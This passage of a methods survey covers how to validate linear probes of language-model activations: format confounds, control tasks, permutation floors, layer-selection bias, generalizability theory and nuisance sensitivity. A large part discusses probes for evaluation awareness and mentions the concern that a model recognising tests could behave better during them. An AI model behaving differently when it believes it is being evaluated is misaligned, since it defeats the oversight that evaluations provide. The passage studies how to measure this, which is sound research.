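Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the separation comes entirely from format. They predicted each activation from the benchmark's name, the number of answer options and the length of the response, subtracted the prediction, and fitted the probe again. Its accuracy fell to 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%. However, accuracy would have fallen whatever the probe had learned. Subtracting everything that the benchmark's name predicts leaves three groups with practically the same mean, and logistic regression on groups with equal means does best with all its weights at zero. The procedure would remove a genuine difference between deduction and induction as thoroughly as a difference in format. Sahoo and colleagues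 acknowledge in their limitations section that it may remove real signal, and propose leaving the benchmark's name out of the regression.

The 33.3% accuracy they report for a classifier that uses only the number of options also looks wrong. The number of options identifies every αNLI problem, and a guess between the other two types should be right half the time, which gives about 67%. The safe conclusion is that their design provides no evidence for separate reasoning modes, not that there are none.

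A better design crosses the two properties, so that each format occurs with each label. Devbunova did this for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, which matters to safety researchers because a model that recognises tests could behave better during them. Probes for it typically compare benchmark questions with chat requests. Devbunova added conversational prompts from a test dataset and chat requests rewritten as benchmark questions, then trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B with and without these additions. The table gives the share of each group that the probes classified as a test.

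| Training data | Test, benchmark format | Test, free-form | Real use, benchmark format | Real use, free-form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and chat requests only | 98.8% | 0.0% | 94.5% | 0.0% |
| All four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 7.2% | 0.0% |

The first probe had learned the format. Rewriting chat requests in an academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect on it, so it wasn't relying on formality. The second probe appears to work, but it may only be detecting where the prompts came from. Every real-use prompt came originally from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with chatbots, and every test prompt came from somewhere else, so a probe could get all four columns right by recognising ShareGPT. Ruling this out would require real-use and test prompts from new sources.

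Rewriting can also introduce new differences. The language model that rewrote Devbunova's chat requests sometimes filled in an answer by mistake. With those answers present, the first probe classified only 55–70% of the rewritten multiple-choice requests as tests, so the mistake hid part of the format problem.

### One task in thirty-six framings

Crossing works for nuisance variables the researcher has thought of. A prompt's framing is harder to control because any wording that announces a test also introduces something else, such as supervisors, a leaderboard or an exam. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its direction from 16 pairs of prompts matched in task, style, length and topic, and says the probe is unlikely to capture unrelated features. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested how much such a direction depends on the wording.

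Noël wrote six framings that announce an evaluation and six that describe ordinary deployment, and put identical task text inside each. One evaluation framing, for example, says that human supervisors are watching the session. Pairing each evaluation framing with each deployment framing gives 36 pairs, and each pair yields a difference-of-means direction in each model. He scored every direction on a public set of 400 items, half of them labelled as tests. The score is the largest value of |AUROC − 0.5| at any layer, so 0 means guessing and 0.5 means perfect ranking.

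Here are the scores of four Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) when Noël paired the framing about supervisors with three deployment framings. The last column is the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent midway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
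| A production service | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Someone who tried only the first pair would conclude that larger models are more aware of being tested, but would conclude the opposite from the third pair alone. Over all 36 pairs, the correlation ran from −0.988 to +0.939, with 21 positive and 15 negative. Published results disagree in the same way. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) found that scores rise with size, while *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) found that they fall in Gemma 2 and go up and down in Qwen2.5.

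A correlation over four points could easily be noise, so Noël split the 400 items into halves and recalculated the slope for every framing pair on each half. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after a standard correction for using half the items. The trend therefore comes from the framing pair, not from which items were sampled. But both halves use the same four models, so the check can't show that the trend would continue with a fifth. Noël also repeated the experiment on six sizes of Qwen3 and four of OLMo-2. Both families again produced strong positive and negative correlations, although 67% of the pairs gave a positive one on Qwen3 and 83% on OLMo-2.

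The directions also depend on the framing pair. Two directions calculated from the same pair on separate halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.375, an angle of about 68 degrees. Noël attributes 27% of the variance in the directions to a part that all the pairs share, 40% to the particular evaluation framing and 32% to the deployment framing. The shared part is the best candidate for a concept of being tested, though it would also include anything else the evaluation framings have in common, such as a formal tone.

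A single task reproduced the full direction for its framing pair at a cosine of 0.99, so for this purpose a contrast set with a thousand tasks and one framing on each side is not much better than a single example. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) saw similar disagreement in steering experiments. Seven types of prompt for the same behaviour gave vectors that often pointed in different directions, though each type steered the model the intended way on average.

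Even with the framing fixed, small choices in the code affect the scores. Noël wrote 12 versions of the scoring procedure that all fit the published description but differ in details such as which tokens to average and how the prompt file marks line breaks. These choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance in scores, more than any other factor in that comparison. During the project, a file conversion that changed the line breaks reversed the sign of a main result.

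### How many framings a comparison needs

Psychologists have a method for scores that depend on how someone chose to take the measurement. In generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues published in 1972, the researcher splits the variance of a score into parts and asks how well the scores would rank the same objects under a new set of conditions. Here the objects are models, and the conditions are framings and items. With k framing pairs and n blocks of items, the generalizability coefficient is

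G = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘf/k + σ²ₘᵢ/n + σ²ᵣ/(kn))

- σ²ₘ is the variance between models after averaging over framings and items.
- σ²ₘf is the variance that arises because different framings favour different models.
- σ²ₘᵢ is the same for items.
- σ²ᵣ is what remains.

The formula leaves out the effect of a framing that raises every model's score equally, because that effect doesn't change the ranking. G runs from 0 to 1. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) cites a convention that a G of 0.80 is enough for decisions about individual cases and 0.70 is enough for decisions about groups.

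Suppose the four variances are 2, 6, 0.5 and 1.5. With one framing pair and one block of items, G = 2/(2 + 6 + 0.5 + 1.5) = 0.20. Adding framings and adding items have very different effects:

| Framing pairs (k) | Item blocks (n) | Denominator | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 + 6 + 0.5 + 1.5 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 100 | 2 + 6 + 0.005 + 0.015 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 + 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.15 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 4 | 2 + 0.6 + 0.125 + 0.0375 | 0.72 |
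| 20 | 4 | 2 + 0.3 + 0.125 + 0.01875 | 0.82 |

If the only framing used happens to favour the smallest model, testing a hundred blocks of items will give a very precise estimate that still includes that advantage. Only averaging over other framings, which favour other models, can cancel it out.

Noël's measured variances were far less favourable than these. Differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the score, and the interaction between models and framings was 13.4 times as large as the interaction between models and items. G was 0.018 for a single framing pair. Unlimited items would raise it to 0.021. Unlimited framings, with the experiment's four blocks of items, would raise it to 0.541, so no number of framings would bring it to 0.80 on these four models.

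Noël nevertheless recommends about nine framings, assuming that the models really differ as much as the published scores suggest. That assumption is generous, because each published score came from a single framing. The scores of the four models span 0.102, but the span shrank to 0.023 when Noël averaged over all 36 pairs. The OLMo-2 results support the recommendation better, since the variance between models was larger and the same formula gave ten framings without any assumption about published scores. But a stricter analysis of the Qwen2.5 data, which treats the evaluation and deployment framings as separate factors, requires 56 evaluation framings. Nine is best read as a rough minimum for ranking models on this concept. A researcher studying social force would have to estimate the variances again, using several wordings of the authority, the group and the insistent user, and several neutral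 wordings for comparison.

### Scores that a meaningless direction can reach

Noël's second finding is that the 400 scoring items differ in format according to their label. Those labelled as tests are synthetic multiple-choice questions, and the others are real requests from users. A bag-of-words classifier separates them at an AUROC of 0.993, using words such as "choice" for the tests and "write" and "message" for the user requests, while length alone gives 0.595. Any direction related to format will therefore score well on these items. The classifier's result doesn't show that it beats the probes, because it trained on labels from this set and the probes didn't.

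Almost any direction will score above chance. Along a random direction, the expected squared gap between the two groups, measured in standard deviations, is roughly |δ|²/tr(Σ), where δ is the difference between their mean activations, Σ is the covariance matrix within the groups, and tr(Σ) is the total variance over all dimensions. If the groups differed along only one of d dimensions, this ratio would be about 1/d. Noël measured ratios a hundred to a thousand times larger, because a difference in format affects many dimensions at once. Random directions at a single layer averaged an AUROC of 0.60, and picking the best layer raises the score.

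A published score should be compared with a floor, which is the score that a direction with no information about the concept gets under the same procedure. Noël calculated floors for four of Manek's published scores by adapting a control task with arbitrary labels. Manek's contrast set has about 200 questions, each with one answer labelled evaluation and one labelled deployment. Each question i gives two activations, aᵢ and bᵢ, and the direction is the average of aᵢ − bᵢ. To calculate the floors, Noël randomly multiplied each difference by +1 or −1 before averaging, and repeated this 200 times. This makes the labels arbitrary but leaves the rest of the procedure unchanged.

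The meaningless directions scored between 70% and 116% of the published scores. Manek's code contains two ways of formatting the prompts, with no record of which one produced the published numbers, so each model has two floors, one for each format. The 7B model's published score of 0.190 is below both of its floors (0.220 and 0.203). The 0.5B model's score of 0.211 is two standard deviations above one floor (0.148) but barely above the other (0.206). No model's score was two standard deviations above both of its floors. The models may still represent being tested, but this test set is a poor place to look for it because format alone accounts for so much of the score.

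### How far the result extends

The main estimates rest on four models of at most 7 billion parameters, which leaves three degrees of freedom for the variance between models, so the coefficients are very uncertain. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of safety benchmarks, estimated a generalizability coefficient of 0.251 from five models, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.879. Noël's replications, which included models of up to 32 billion parameters, gave coefficients for a single framing pair of 0.053 and 0.067 on Qwen3, depending on the prompt format, and 0.263 on OLMo-2. The framing interaction was larger than the variance between models in all of these replications, but by widely varying amounts.

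The framings are also Noël's own. An agent in the middle of a job and a person chatting in private differ in much more than the absence of a test, and a narrower set of framings would have produced more similar correlations. Noël replies that both published correlations lie within the range of his 36 correlations, so his framings are no more extreme than the field's. This is weak support because almost any correlation would fall between −0.988 and +0.939.

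One published result survived the correction that Noël was able to apply. Chaudhary and colleagues studied 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, and the models' scores correlated with size at 0.600. Noël estimated how much of each score came from picking the best of many layers. It was 30% for the median model but hardly varied with size, so subtracting it only lowered the correlation to 0.561. Manek's main claim, that the best layer is earlier in larger models, was less robust. When Noël resampled the items, the best layer typically ranged over a quarter of the network, so the data can't establish where it is.

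The surviving correlation has passed only the weaker of the two checks. The stronger one, a permuted-label floor, would have required the original contrast set and new runs on models of up to 70 billion parameters. Chaudhary and colleagues also used a single contrast set and left the Qwen models out of their main analysis, partly because of reports that Qwen's training data contained benchmark questions. In Noël's experiment, small Qwen2.5 models outscored large ones under exactly half of the framing pairs, so the framing may have produced the pattern that made Qwen look anomalous.

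## Separating what the probe learned from what the model encodes

A probe could separate two groups of prompts without detecting the concept, even if the groups differed only in that concept. Each activation has so many entries that a flat boundary can split a few thousand activations according to any labels a researcher chooses.

### Separation from geometry alone

In 1965 Thomas Cover counted the labellings that a flat boundary can produce. Take n points in d dimensions and label each one 0 or 1, which gives 2ⁿ possible labellings. Assume that the points are in general position, meaning that no three lie on a line, no four on a plane, and so on as far as the dimension allows. The number of labellings that a hyperplane (the points where w·h + b = 0) can separate is then

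C(n, d) = 2 × [(n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d)]

The proof adds points one at a time, as *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) explains. If a hyperplane that separates the old points can also pass through the new one, tilting it slightly can put the new point on either side, so one labelling becomes two. If none can, the new point can take only one label.

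Dividing by 2ⁿ gives the share of labellings that a hyperplane can separate, which equals the chance of getting at most d heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. When n is at most d + 1, there are at most d tosses, so the share is 100%. When n is 2(d + 1), there are 2d + 1 tosses, and "at most d heads" means fewer heads than tails, so the share is half.

The six points A to F used earlier to compare two directions are an example of the second case, with d = 2 and n = 6. A line can separate 32 of their 64 possible labellings, so if the labels had been assigned by coin toss, a line could have separated them perfectly half the time. The perfect AUROC of the logistic-regression direction was therefore weak evidence.

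Many models with 7 or 8 billion parameters have activations with 4,096 entries. A linear probe on such a model can separate any 2,000 prompts whose activations are in general position, whether the labels mark social pressure or were assigned by coin flips. The share of possible two-class labelings that a probe can separate stays at 100% up to 4,097 prompts and is still 98% at 8,000, but falls to about 1% at 8,400. *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) describes this drop as approaching a sudden step as the dimension grows.

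*Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes that points not in general position allow fewer labellings. For instance, a linear probe can't separate two prompts with identical activations. But tiny differences are enough to put points in general position, and an unregularised probe can exploit them.

Perfect separation of the training prompts is almost no evidence that the model encodes the concept, and only held-out scores count. A probe trained on labels assigned by coin toss will be right about half the time on new prompts. Even held-out scores can reflect shortcuts in the contrast set, or memorization by the probe if the test prompts repeat something from training.

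### Control tasks

Words recur in every text, so a probe that labels words can always draw on memorized labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much this helps. They studied part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, verb and so on, using ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018. Their control task has four steps.

1. For every distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 tags at random, in the proportions in which the real tags occur.
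2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence. If "love" draws the tag for numbers, it is a number everywhere.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict the arbitrary tags, and test it on new sentences.
4. Subtract this accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

ELMo can't have learned the arbitrary tags, because they were created after it was trained, but the probe can learn them by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

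| Probe | Real tags | Arbitrary tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real tags and 21.6 points higher on the arbitrary ones, so its small advantage on the real tags may come from memorising. The linear probe can memorise too, since it predicted 71% of the arbitrary tags correctly.

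Selectivity also changed how Hewitt and Liang compared layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). They suggest that the first layer makes words easier to recognise but doesn't necessarily represent grammar better.

These figures are mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the method, and its weaknesses have become clearer. Control accuracy depends on the activations as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the activations came from a randomly initialised model. Selectivity can also be negative even when the model represents the property. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), probes on two Pythia models predicted arbitrary word labels better than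 they predicted the distance between grammatically linked words, because a word's identity is so easy to read from the activations. Selectivity for that distance still rose steadily as the models trained, so it was useful for comparing stages of training.

A bigger problem for loose concepts is that a surface feature can predict the real labels but not arbitrary ones. Suppose every prompt with social pressure is long and every neutral prompt is short. A probe for length would score 100% on the real labels and about 50% on arbitrary ones, a selectivity of 50 percentage points. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to show that the activations encode the target property, but in this example it shows only that they encode length.

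### Control tasks for whole prompts

Belinkov points out that control tasks suit properties of words, but that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, assigned each benchmark question a fixed random answer from A to D. If each question occurs only once, no probe can predict the letter of a held-out question better than chance, so control accuracy will be about 25% and selectivity will just be accuracy on the real task minus chance.

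A control task needs a feature that recurs in both training and test data, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses position. Its probes predict whether an activation taken from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the right answer when transplanted into another run. Activations from early positions succeed more often. One control gives all activations at the same position the same random label, which measures how well a probe can do by recognising positions. Another shuffles the real labels within each position, so a probe can learn how often each position succeeds but not which activations do. Beating this second control therefore requires information beyond position.

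In a study of social force, the recurring element would usually be the framing. Suppose a researcher wraps 20 framings, ten with pressure and ten without, around 100 questions and splits the 2,000 prompts at random. The control task would randomly assign one label to ten framings and the other label to the remaining ten, keeping each framing's label the same across all questions. Because every framing occurs in the training data, a probe could well learn these labels almost perfectly. That would show that the probe could have reached its original accuracy without any concept of pressure, by memorizing the label of each framing. Testing on framings absent from training would rule out this explanation.

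Control tasks can also expose a scoring rule that is too generous. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) counted a probe as correct if the right answer was among its ten best guesses. On a task with only about eight colours as answers, a small neural network probing one Llama model scored 0.824 with the real labels and 0.882 with arbitrary ones. The same thing happened with five other models, and without the control all six would have looked like successes.

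### What the other controls rule out

| Control | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Permuted labels | Luck, leaks between training and test data, and gains from trying many settings | Any real difference between the groups, including format |
| Random directions | That almost any direction would score as well | That the fitted direction follows a neighbouring concept |
| Randomly initialised copy of the model | That the tokens and the architecture are enough | That training made a shortcut easier to read |
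| Regularisation and dimension limits | That the probe needed its spare capacity | Shortcuts simple enough for a restricted probe |
| Description length | That the probe needed many labels or a complicated rule | Shortcuts that are easy to learn |

To permute labels, a researcher shuffles them among the prompts and repeats the whole probing procedure. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) did this for 13 models, using a three-way label for the state of the evidence supplied to the model. Accuracy was 0.69 to 0.91 with the real labels and averaged 0.332 with shuffled ones. The paper interprets this difference as evidence that the probes depend on meaningful labels. But shuffling breaks the link between the labels and every feature of the prompts, including word choice and layout, so a probe that had learned only the layout would also have lost accuracy.

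If five rewordings of a question share a label, they should still share one after the shuffle. *Refit the Probe* (2026) therefore shuffled the labels of whole sequences. On its two-way task, the control averages stayed between 0.498 and 0.502, while the real probes scored at least 0.9997. It used ten permutations, which is enough for a gap that large. Smaller gaps require more, because even a real score that exceeds all ten has a p-value of 1/11, or about 0.09.

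The choice of which labels to shuffle also matters. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which probes for a loosely defined social concept, shuffles the training labels but not the test labels. This design can reveal that the test groups are easy to separate, but the average score may hide it. If half of the shuffled probes have an AUROC of 0.7 and the other half 0.3, the average is 0.5. The average distance from 0.5, which is 0.2 here, shows how well a meaningless direction can separate the groups if the researcher is free to reverse its sign.

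A random direction takes less compute to test because it requires no training. It is also an easy baseline to beat, since only the probe learned from labelled data. A random projection is a different control despite the similar name. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* replaces each activation with its scores along 64 random directions and trains a probe on those scores. They retain part of the original information, so the paper rightly treats this as a test of compression rather than a chance baseline.

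A randomly initialised copy of the model has the same architecture but no training. Its activations still depend on the input tokens, so a probe can perform well on them. Hewitt and Liang tested this with ELMo by keeping its trained word vectors and using untrained layers above them. A linear probe for parts of speech reached 96.3% accuracy, only 0.9 points below the 97.2% it reached on the trained first layer. The gap was 9.8 points (79.9% against 89.7%) on the harder task of finding the word on which each word grammatically depends. Randomising the word vectors too would usually lower the baseline, so researchers should state whether they did so.

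In the ELMo experiments, penalising large weights (regularisation), limiting the number of dimensions the probe could use and training on fewer sentences could each raise selectivity with little loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training and was then the most popular method, did not reliably raise it. Dimension limits also make training scores somewhat more informative. By Cover's formula, a hyperplane in 64 dimensions has practically no chance of separating 2,000 points with random labels, so perfect separation there would show that the labels weren't arbitrary, provided the researcher chose the 64 dimensions without looking at the labels. But a dimension limit may not stop a probe from using a difference in format between the classes, because one dimension can be enough for that.

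### Counting the cost of learning

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In the easier version, the sender transmits the first block of labels uncompressed. Both sides then train a probe on all the labels sent so far, use it to compress the next block, and repeat until every label has been sent. A label to which the probe gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits.

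For example, 400 prompts might be labeled yes or no for each of two concepts. For both concepts, the probe eventually gives each correct label a probability of 0.9, at which point a label takes 0.15 bits to encode. The probe needs 50 prompts to reach that probability for the first concept and 300 for the second, and until then each label takes a full bit. The totals are 50 + 350 × 0.15 ≈ 103 bits and 300 + 100 × 0.15 ≈ 315 bits. The first concept was far easier to learn, although the probe's final accuracy is the same for both.

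Voita and Titov tried this on ELMo with Hewitt and Liang's two sets of tags. On the vectors below the first layer, their probe was more accurate on the arbitrary tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but sending the arbitrary tags took 302 kilobits, compared with 173 for the real ones. Of the ten probe designs they tested, eight were more accurate on the arbitrary tags, but the real tags had the shorter description length in all ten.

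A short description shows that the labels follow a regular pattern in the activations, but that pattern may be a shortcut such as layout or length, which are among the easiest patterns to learn. Ray Choudhury and Kalra also question whether the method is necessary. When they removed the test items that a probe could answer from memory, untrained models lost more accuracy than trained ones in 11 of 17 datasets, and a clear gap appeared between the two without any change to the probe. They attribute the failure of earlier comparisons largely to the data.

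### The cost of picking the best layer

Researchers usually fit a probe at every layer and report the best one. Even with no signal, the best of several scores will look better than chance. If the scores of the positive and negative items come from the same distribution, the standard error of the AUROC is

√[(n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12 n₊n₋)]

With 200 items in each group, this is √(401/480,000), or about 0.029. The table shows how far the best layer's score would be from 0.5 if the layers were independent and the researcher could reverse the sign of any direction.

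| Layers tried | Median distance from 0.5 | Distance exceeded 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.019 | 0.057 |
| 10 | 0.053 | 0.081 |
| 32 | 0.066 | 0.091 |

An AUROC of 0.57 would be statistically significant for a layer chosen in advance, but unremarkable as the best of ten layers. Trying several token positions or regularisation strengths at each layer further raises the AUROC needed for significance.

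Neighbouring layers are not independent, because each one adds a small update to the same running sum, and this reduces the gain from selection. Yet real floors are often much higher than those in the table. Noël, for example, measured 0.148 to 0.220 for evaluation awareness. The main reason is that the formula assumes the groups have the same distribution of scores, whereas a difference in format separates them even along an arbitrary direction. Repeated wording raises the floor further. If 400 items come from 40 templates, and all versions of a template get nearly the same score, the effective sample is closer to 20 per group and the standard error rises to 0.092.

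A researcher can avoid the gain from selection by choosing the layer on one set of prompts and reporting the score on another. If there are too few prompts to split, the researcher can instead choose the best layer again within every permutation, so that the floor includes the same gain. A separate test set won't remove the part of the floor that comes from format, because its prompts have the same formats.

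### The case for a more powerful probe

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue for using the best-performing probe, whereas most of these controls treat a powerful probe as a danger. They frame probing as estimating the mutual information between activations and a label, which is how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the label. Apart from sampling error, any probe gives a lower bound on this quantity, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, asking whether the activations encode the property or the probe learned the task is a "false dichotomy". They also see no reason to penalise memorisation, since it is a normal part of knowing a language.

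They acknowledge an awkward consequence of their argument, that a perfect probe would reveal something about language but nothing about the model. Two different sentences almost never produce exactly the same activations, so in principle someone could reconstruct a sentence from its activations. The activations therefore contain exactly as much information about any property of the sentence as the sentence does. The Stanford NLP Group's *Designing and Interpreting Probes* compares this to training a classifier on a camera's photographs, which does not show that the camera has learned to classify images.

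Pimentel and colleagues conclude that probing should focus on how easily information can be extracted, and concede that simple probes may show whether the information is arranged in a way that later parts of a system could use. In theory, the language model BERT's activations hold at least as much information about parts of speech as fixed word vectors do, but in six of eleven languages the estimate for BERT was lower because the probes had limited training data. So even their most powerful probes were partly measuring how easy the task was to learn.

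Restricting the probe to linear functions makes sense when the claim is about a direction. If someone says that a model represents social force as a direction, and then adds or subtracts that direction, a neural network that decodes social force from the activations is no evidence for the claim. The appropriate measure is the information that a linear function can extract. *Conditional probing* (2021) defines usable information relative to a chosen family of probes, which can be linear models. Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation, so a model's layers may make a property linearly readable from the activations even if no linear function could read it from the words. *Conditional probing* also measures what the activations add to a baseline, by comparing a probe that gets both with one that gets only the baseline. With word counts as the baseline, a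 gain would mean that the activations make something available to a linear probe that the word counts don't.

Because the probe is restricted to linear functions, its failure doesn't show that the information is absent. Researchers must also still choose the probe's regularisation and dimension. *Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends reporting accuracy over a range of probe complexities instead of defending one setting. For a linear claim, researchers could plot held-out AUROC against the number of dimensions the probe may use. If a probe limited to 5 dimensions does nearly as well as one using 4,096, spare capacity probably doesn't explain the score.

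## Testing whether the score tracks knowledge or something correlated with it

A probe that passes its control tasks has learned something in the activations, but it may be a mixture of the target concept and a correlated one. Klein gave the example of the score T + 0.5N, which ranks examples perfectly by the target T but still changes when only the nuisance N changes. The same is true for any weight on N between 0 and 1.

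Even a score that depends mostly on the nuisance can look excellent. Suppose the nuisance N agrees with the target T in 90% of the examples in each class. The score T + 2N weights N twice as heavily as T, but it misranks a pair only if the positive example lacks N and the negative one has it, which happens in 10% × 10% = 1% of pairs.

| Score | AUROC when N agrees with T 90% of the time | AUROC on examples where N and T disagree | Shift when only N changes |
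|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| T + 0.5N | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| T + 2N | 0.99 | 0 | 2 |
| N | 0.90 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a probe's score depends on both knowledge (T) and a correlated property (N). Testing on examples where T and N disagree will reveal the influence of N if the score is T + 2N, because N outweighs T, but not if it is T + 0.5N. Of the two tests, only changing N while keeping T fixed reveals it in both cases, because the score changes with N.

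Psychologists distinguish convergent from discriminant evidence, terms from Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske's 1959 paper on validating tests. Convergent evidence shows that a score agrees with other measures of the same concept, or moves when the concept changes. Discriminant evidence shows that the score doesn't also measure a different concept. The two concepts may still be correlated. For example, restaurants with good food tend to have good service, so a valid service score will correlate with food quality. But it shouldn't change if the food gets worse and the service stays the same.

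### Changing only the nuisance

Klein ran this test on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B in four settings. For each model and setting, he fitted 70 ordinary probes, including difference-of-means vectors and logistic regressions, at seven depths. The nuisance agreed with the target in 50%, 70% or 90% of the training texts. He then edited test texts to change only the nuisance, and divided the average change in score by the average score gap between the two target classes. A result of 0 means no net shift, and 1 means the edit moved the score as far as changing the target would.

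The table shows results for 90% agreement. It includes only probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's, which was at least 0.966 in every row.

| Target | Nuisance | Edits kept | Shift, Qwen | Shift, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of a restaurant's service | Opinion of its food | 86 of 210 | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse, from a biography | Gender | 1,451 of 1,561 | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
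| Negative Amazon review | First-person wording | 736 of 1,083 | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
| Negative Amazon review | Words such as "not" and "never" | 834 of 1,427 | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

The restaurant probes were the most sensitive to their nuisance variable, although they had strong convergent evidence. When an edit changed the opinion of the service, the scores of the most accurate restaurant probes all moved by 0.84 to 1.19, about as far as they should have. Choosing the most accurate probe wouldn't reliably reduce nuisance sensitivity, because its rank correlation with AUROC ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across settings.

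These figures depend on each edit changing only one thing. Crowd workers wrote the restaurant edits, and a language model wrote the others, for example by replacing "doesn't work" with "fails". Two language models then judged each pair of texts without being told which was the original or what was supposed to have changed. Klein kept an edit only if both models judged that the target was the same, the text was still fluent and nothing else important had changed. Both also had to judge that the nuisance had changed, except in the Amazon reviews, where Klein used a word list to check this. When he planted reversed opinions among edits that had already passed, at most 10% of them passed both models' checks.

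Klein also made placebo edits, which replace neutral words with synonyms. These moved the score by a median of only 0.01 to 0.06, so rewording alone doesn't explain the large shifts. The comparison is weakest for the restaurant reviews, where the human rewrites changed much more text than the placebos. That setting also has the fewest edits. The strict filter didn't produce the result, because the shifts for the most accurate Qwen probes were larger with all 210 edits included, at 0.61 to 1.15.

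A fifth dataset shows the harm this could do. Klein trained toxicity probes on comments in which toxicity usually coincided with mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people. The most accurate probes tended to rank harmless comments about these groups as more toxic than toxic comments that mentioned neither. He left this dataset out of the main results because the judges rejected most of the edits, but the ranking doesn't depend on them.

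### Where the sensitivity comes from

The main cause was the training data. People write in the first person about equally often in negative and positive reviews (66% and 68%), so first-person wording barely predicts sentiment. But when Klein selected training reviews in which first-person wording and sentiment agreed 90% of the time, the probes picked up first-person wording more than negation (median shifts of 0.12–0.17 versus 0.05–0.06), even though negation is more common in negative reviews.

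Training the probes on decorrelated data, in which the nuisance is equally common in both classes, removed most of the problem. The best probes' net shifts fell to within 0.08 of zero for the biographies and both kinds of Amazon review, but stayed as high as 0.28 for restaurant reviews on Qwen. In that case, individual edits still moved the score up or down by a median of 0.25.

Geometry explains part of the remaining sensitivity to other concepts. If a probe has direction w and an edit moves the activation by a vector n, the score changes by w·n, which is zero only if w and n are perpendicular. For the restaurant reviews, the service and food directions had a cosine of 0.65 to 0.83, so a difference-of-means vector for service will respond to food even if the training data is balanced. Logistic regression can learn a service direction that is less aligned with food.

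For researchers who can't collect balanced data, Klein recommends keeping a development set with labels for the nuisance and picking the probe that ranks examples best where the nuisance and target disagree. On Qwen, this lowered the chosen probe's sensitivity to food from 0.69 to 0.54. Adding candidate probes that first remove the estimated nuisance direction from the activations lowered it further, to 0.34. For the biographies, sensitivity to gender fell from 0.22 to 0.13 and then to 0.03. The average loss of AUROC was at most 0.012, which is small enough that anyone with nuisance labels should use this method. But a food sensitivity of 0.34 is still too high for a score that is supposed to measure only service.

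Klein tested two fairly small models and one named nuisance variable at a time, so a probe that ignores food could still respond to prices or review length. Some of the accepted edits were also faulty. Two other language models read a sample and flagged 12–22% of the negation edits for changing the opinion, its strength or a fact, or for being broken text. Klein therefore treats passing these tests as necessary but not sufficient for a measurement.

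### Truth probes and the most prominent feature

Likely confounds for a "knowledge" score include the wording of a statement, how probable the text is, and which answer the model prefers. Research on truth probes has encountered all three.

In 2022 Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search, which looks for a truth direction without using any labels. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, describe how it works. Each statement becomes a pair, such as "Cats are mammals. Yes." and "Cats are mammals. No." A linear probe gives the two versions probabilities p₊ and p₋, and training minimises

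loss = (p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is zero if the probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite claims. The second penalizes a probe that outputs 0.5 every time, giving it a loss of 0.25. A perfect truth probe assigns 1 to one version and 0 to the other, so its loss is zero.

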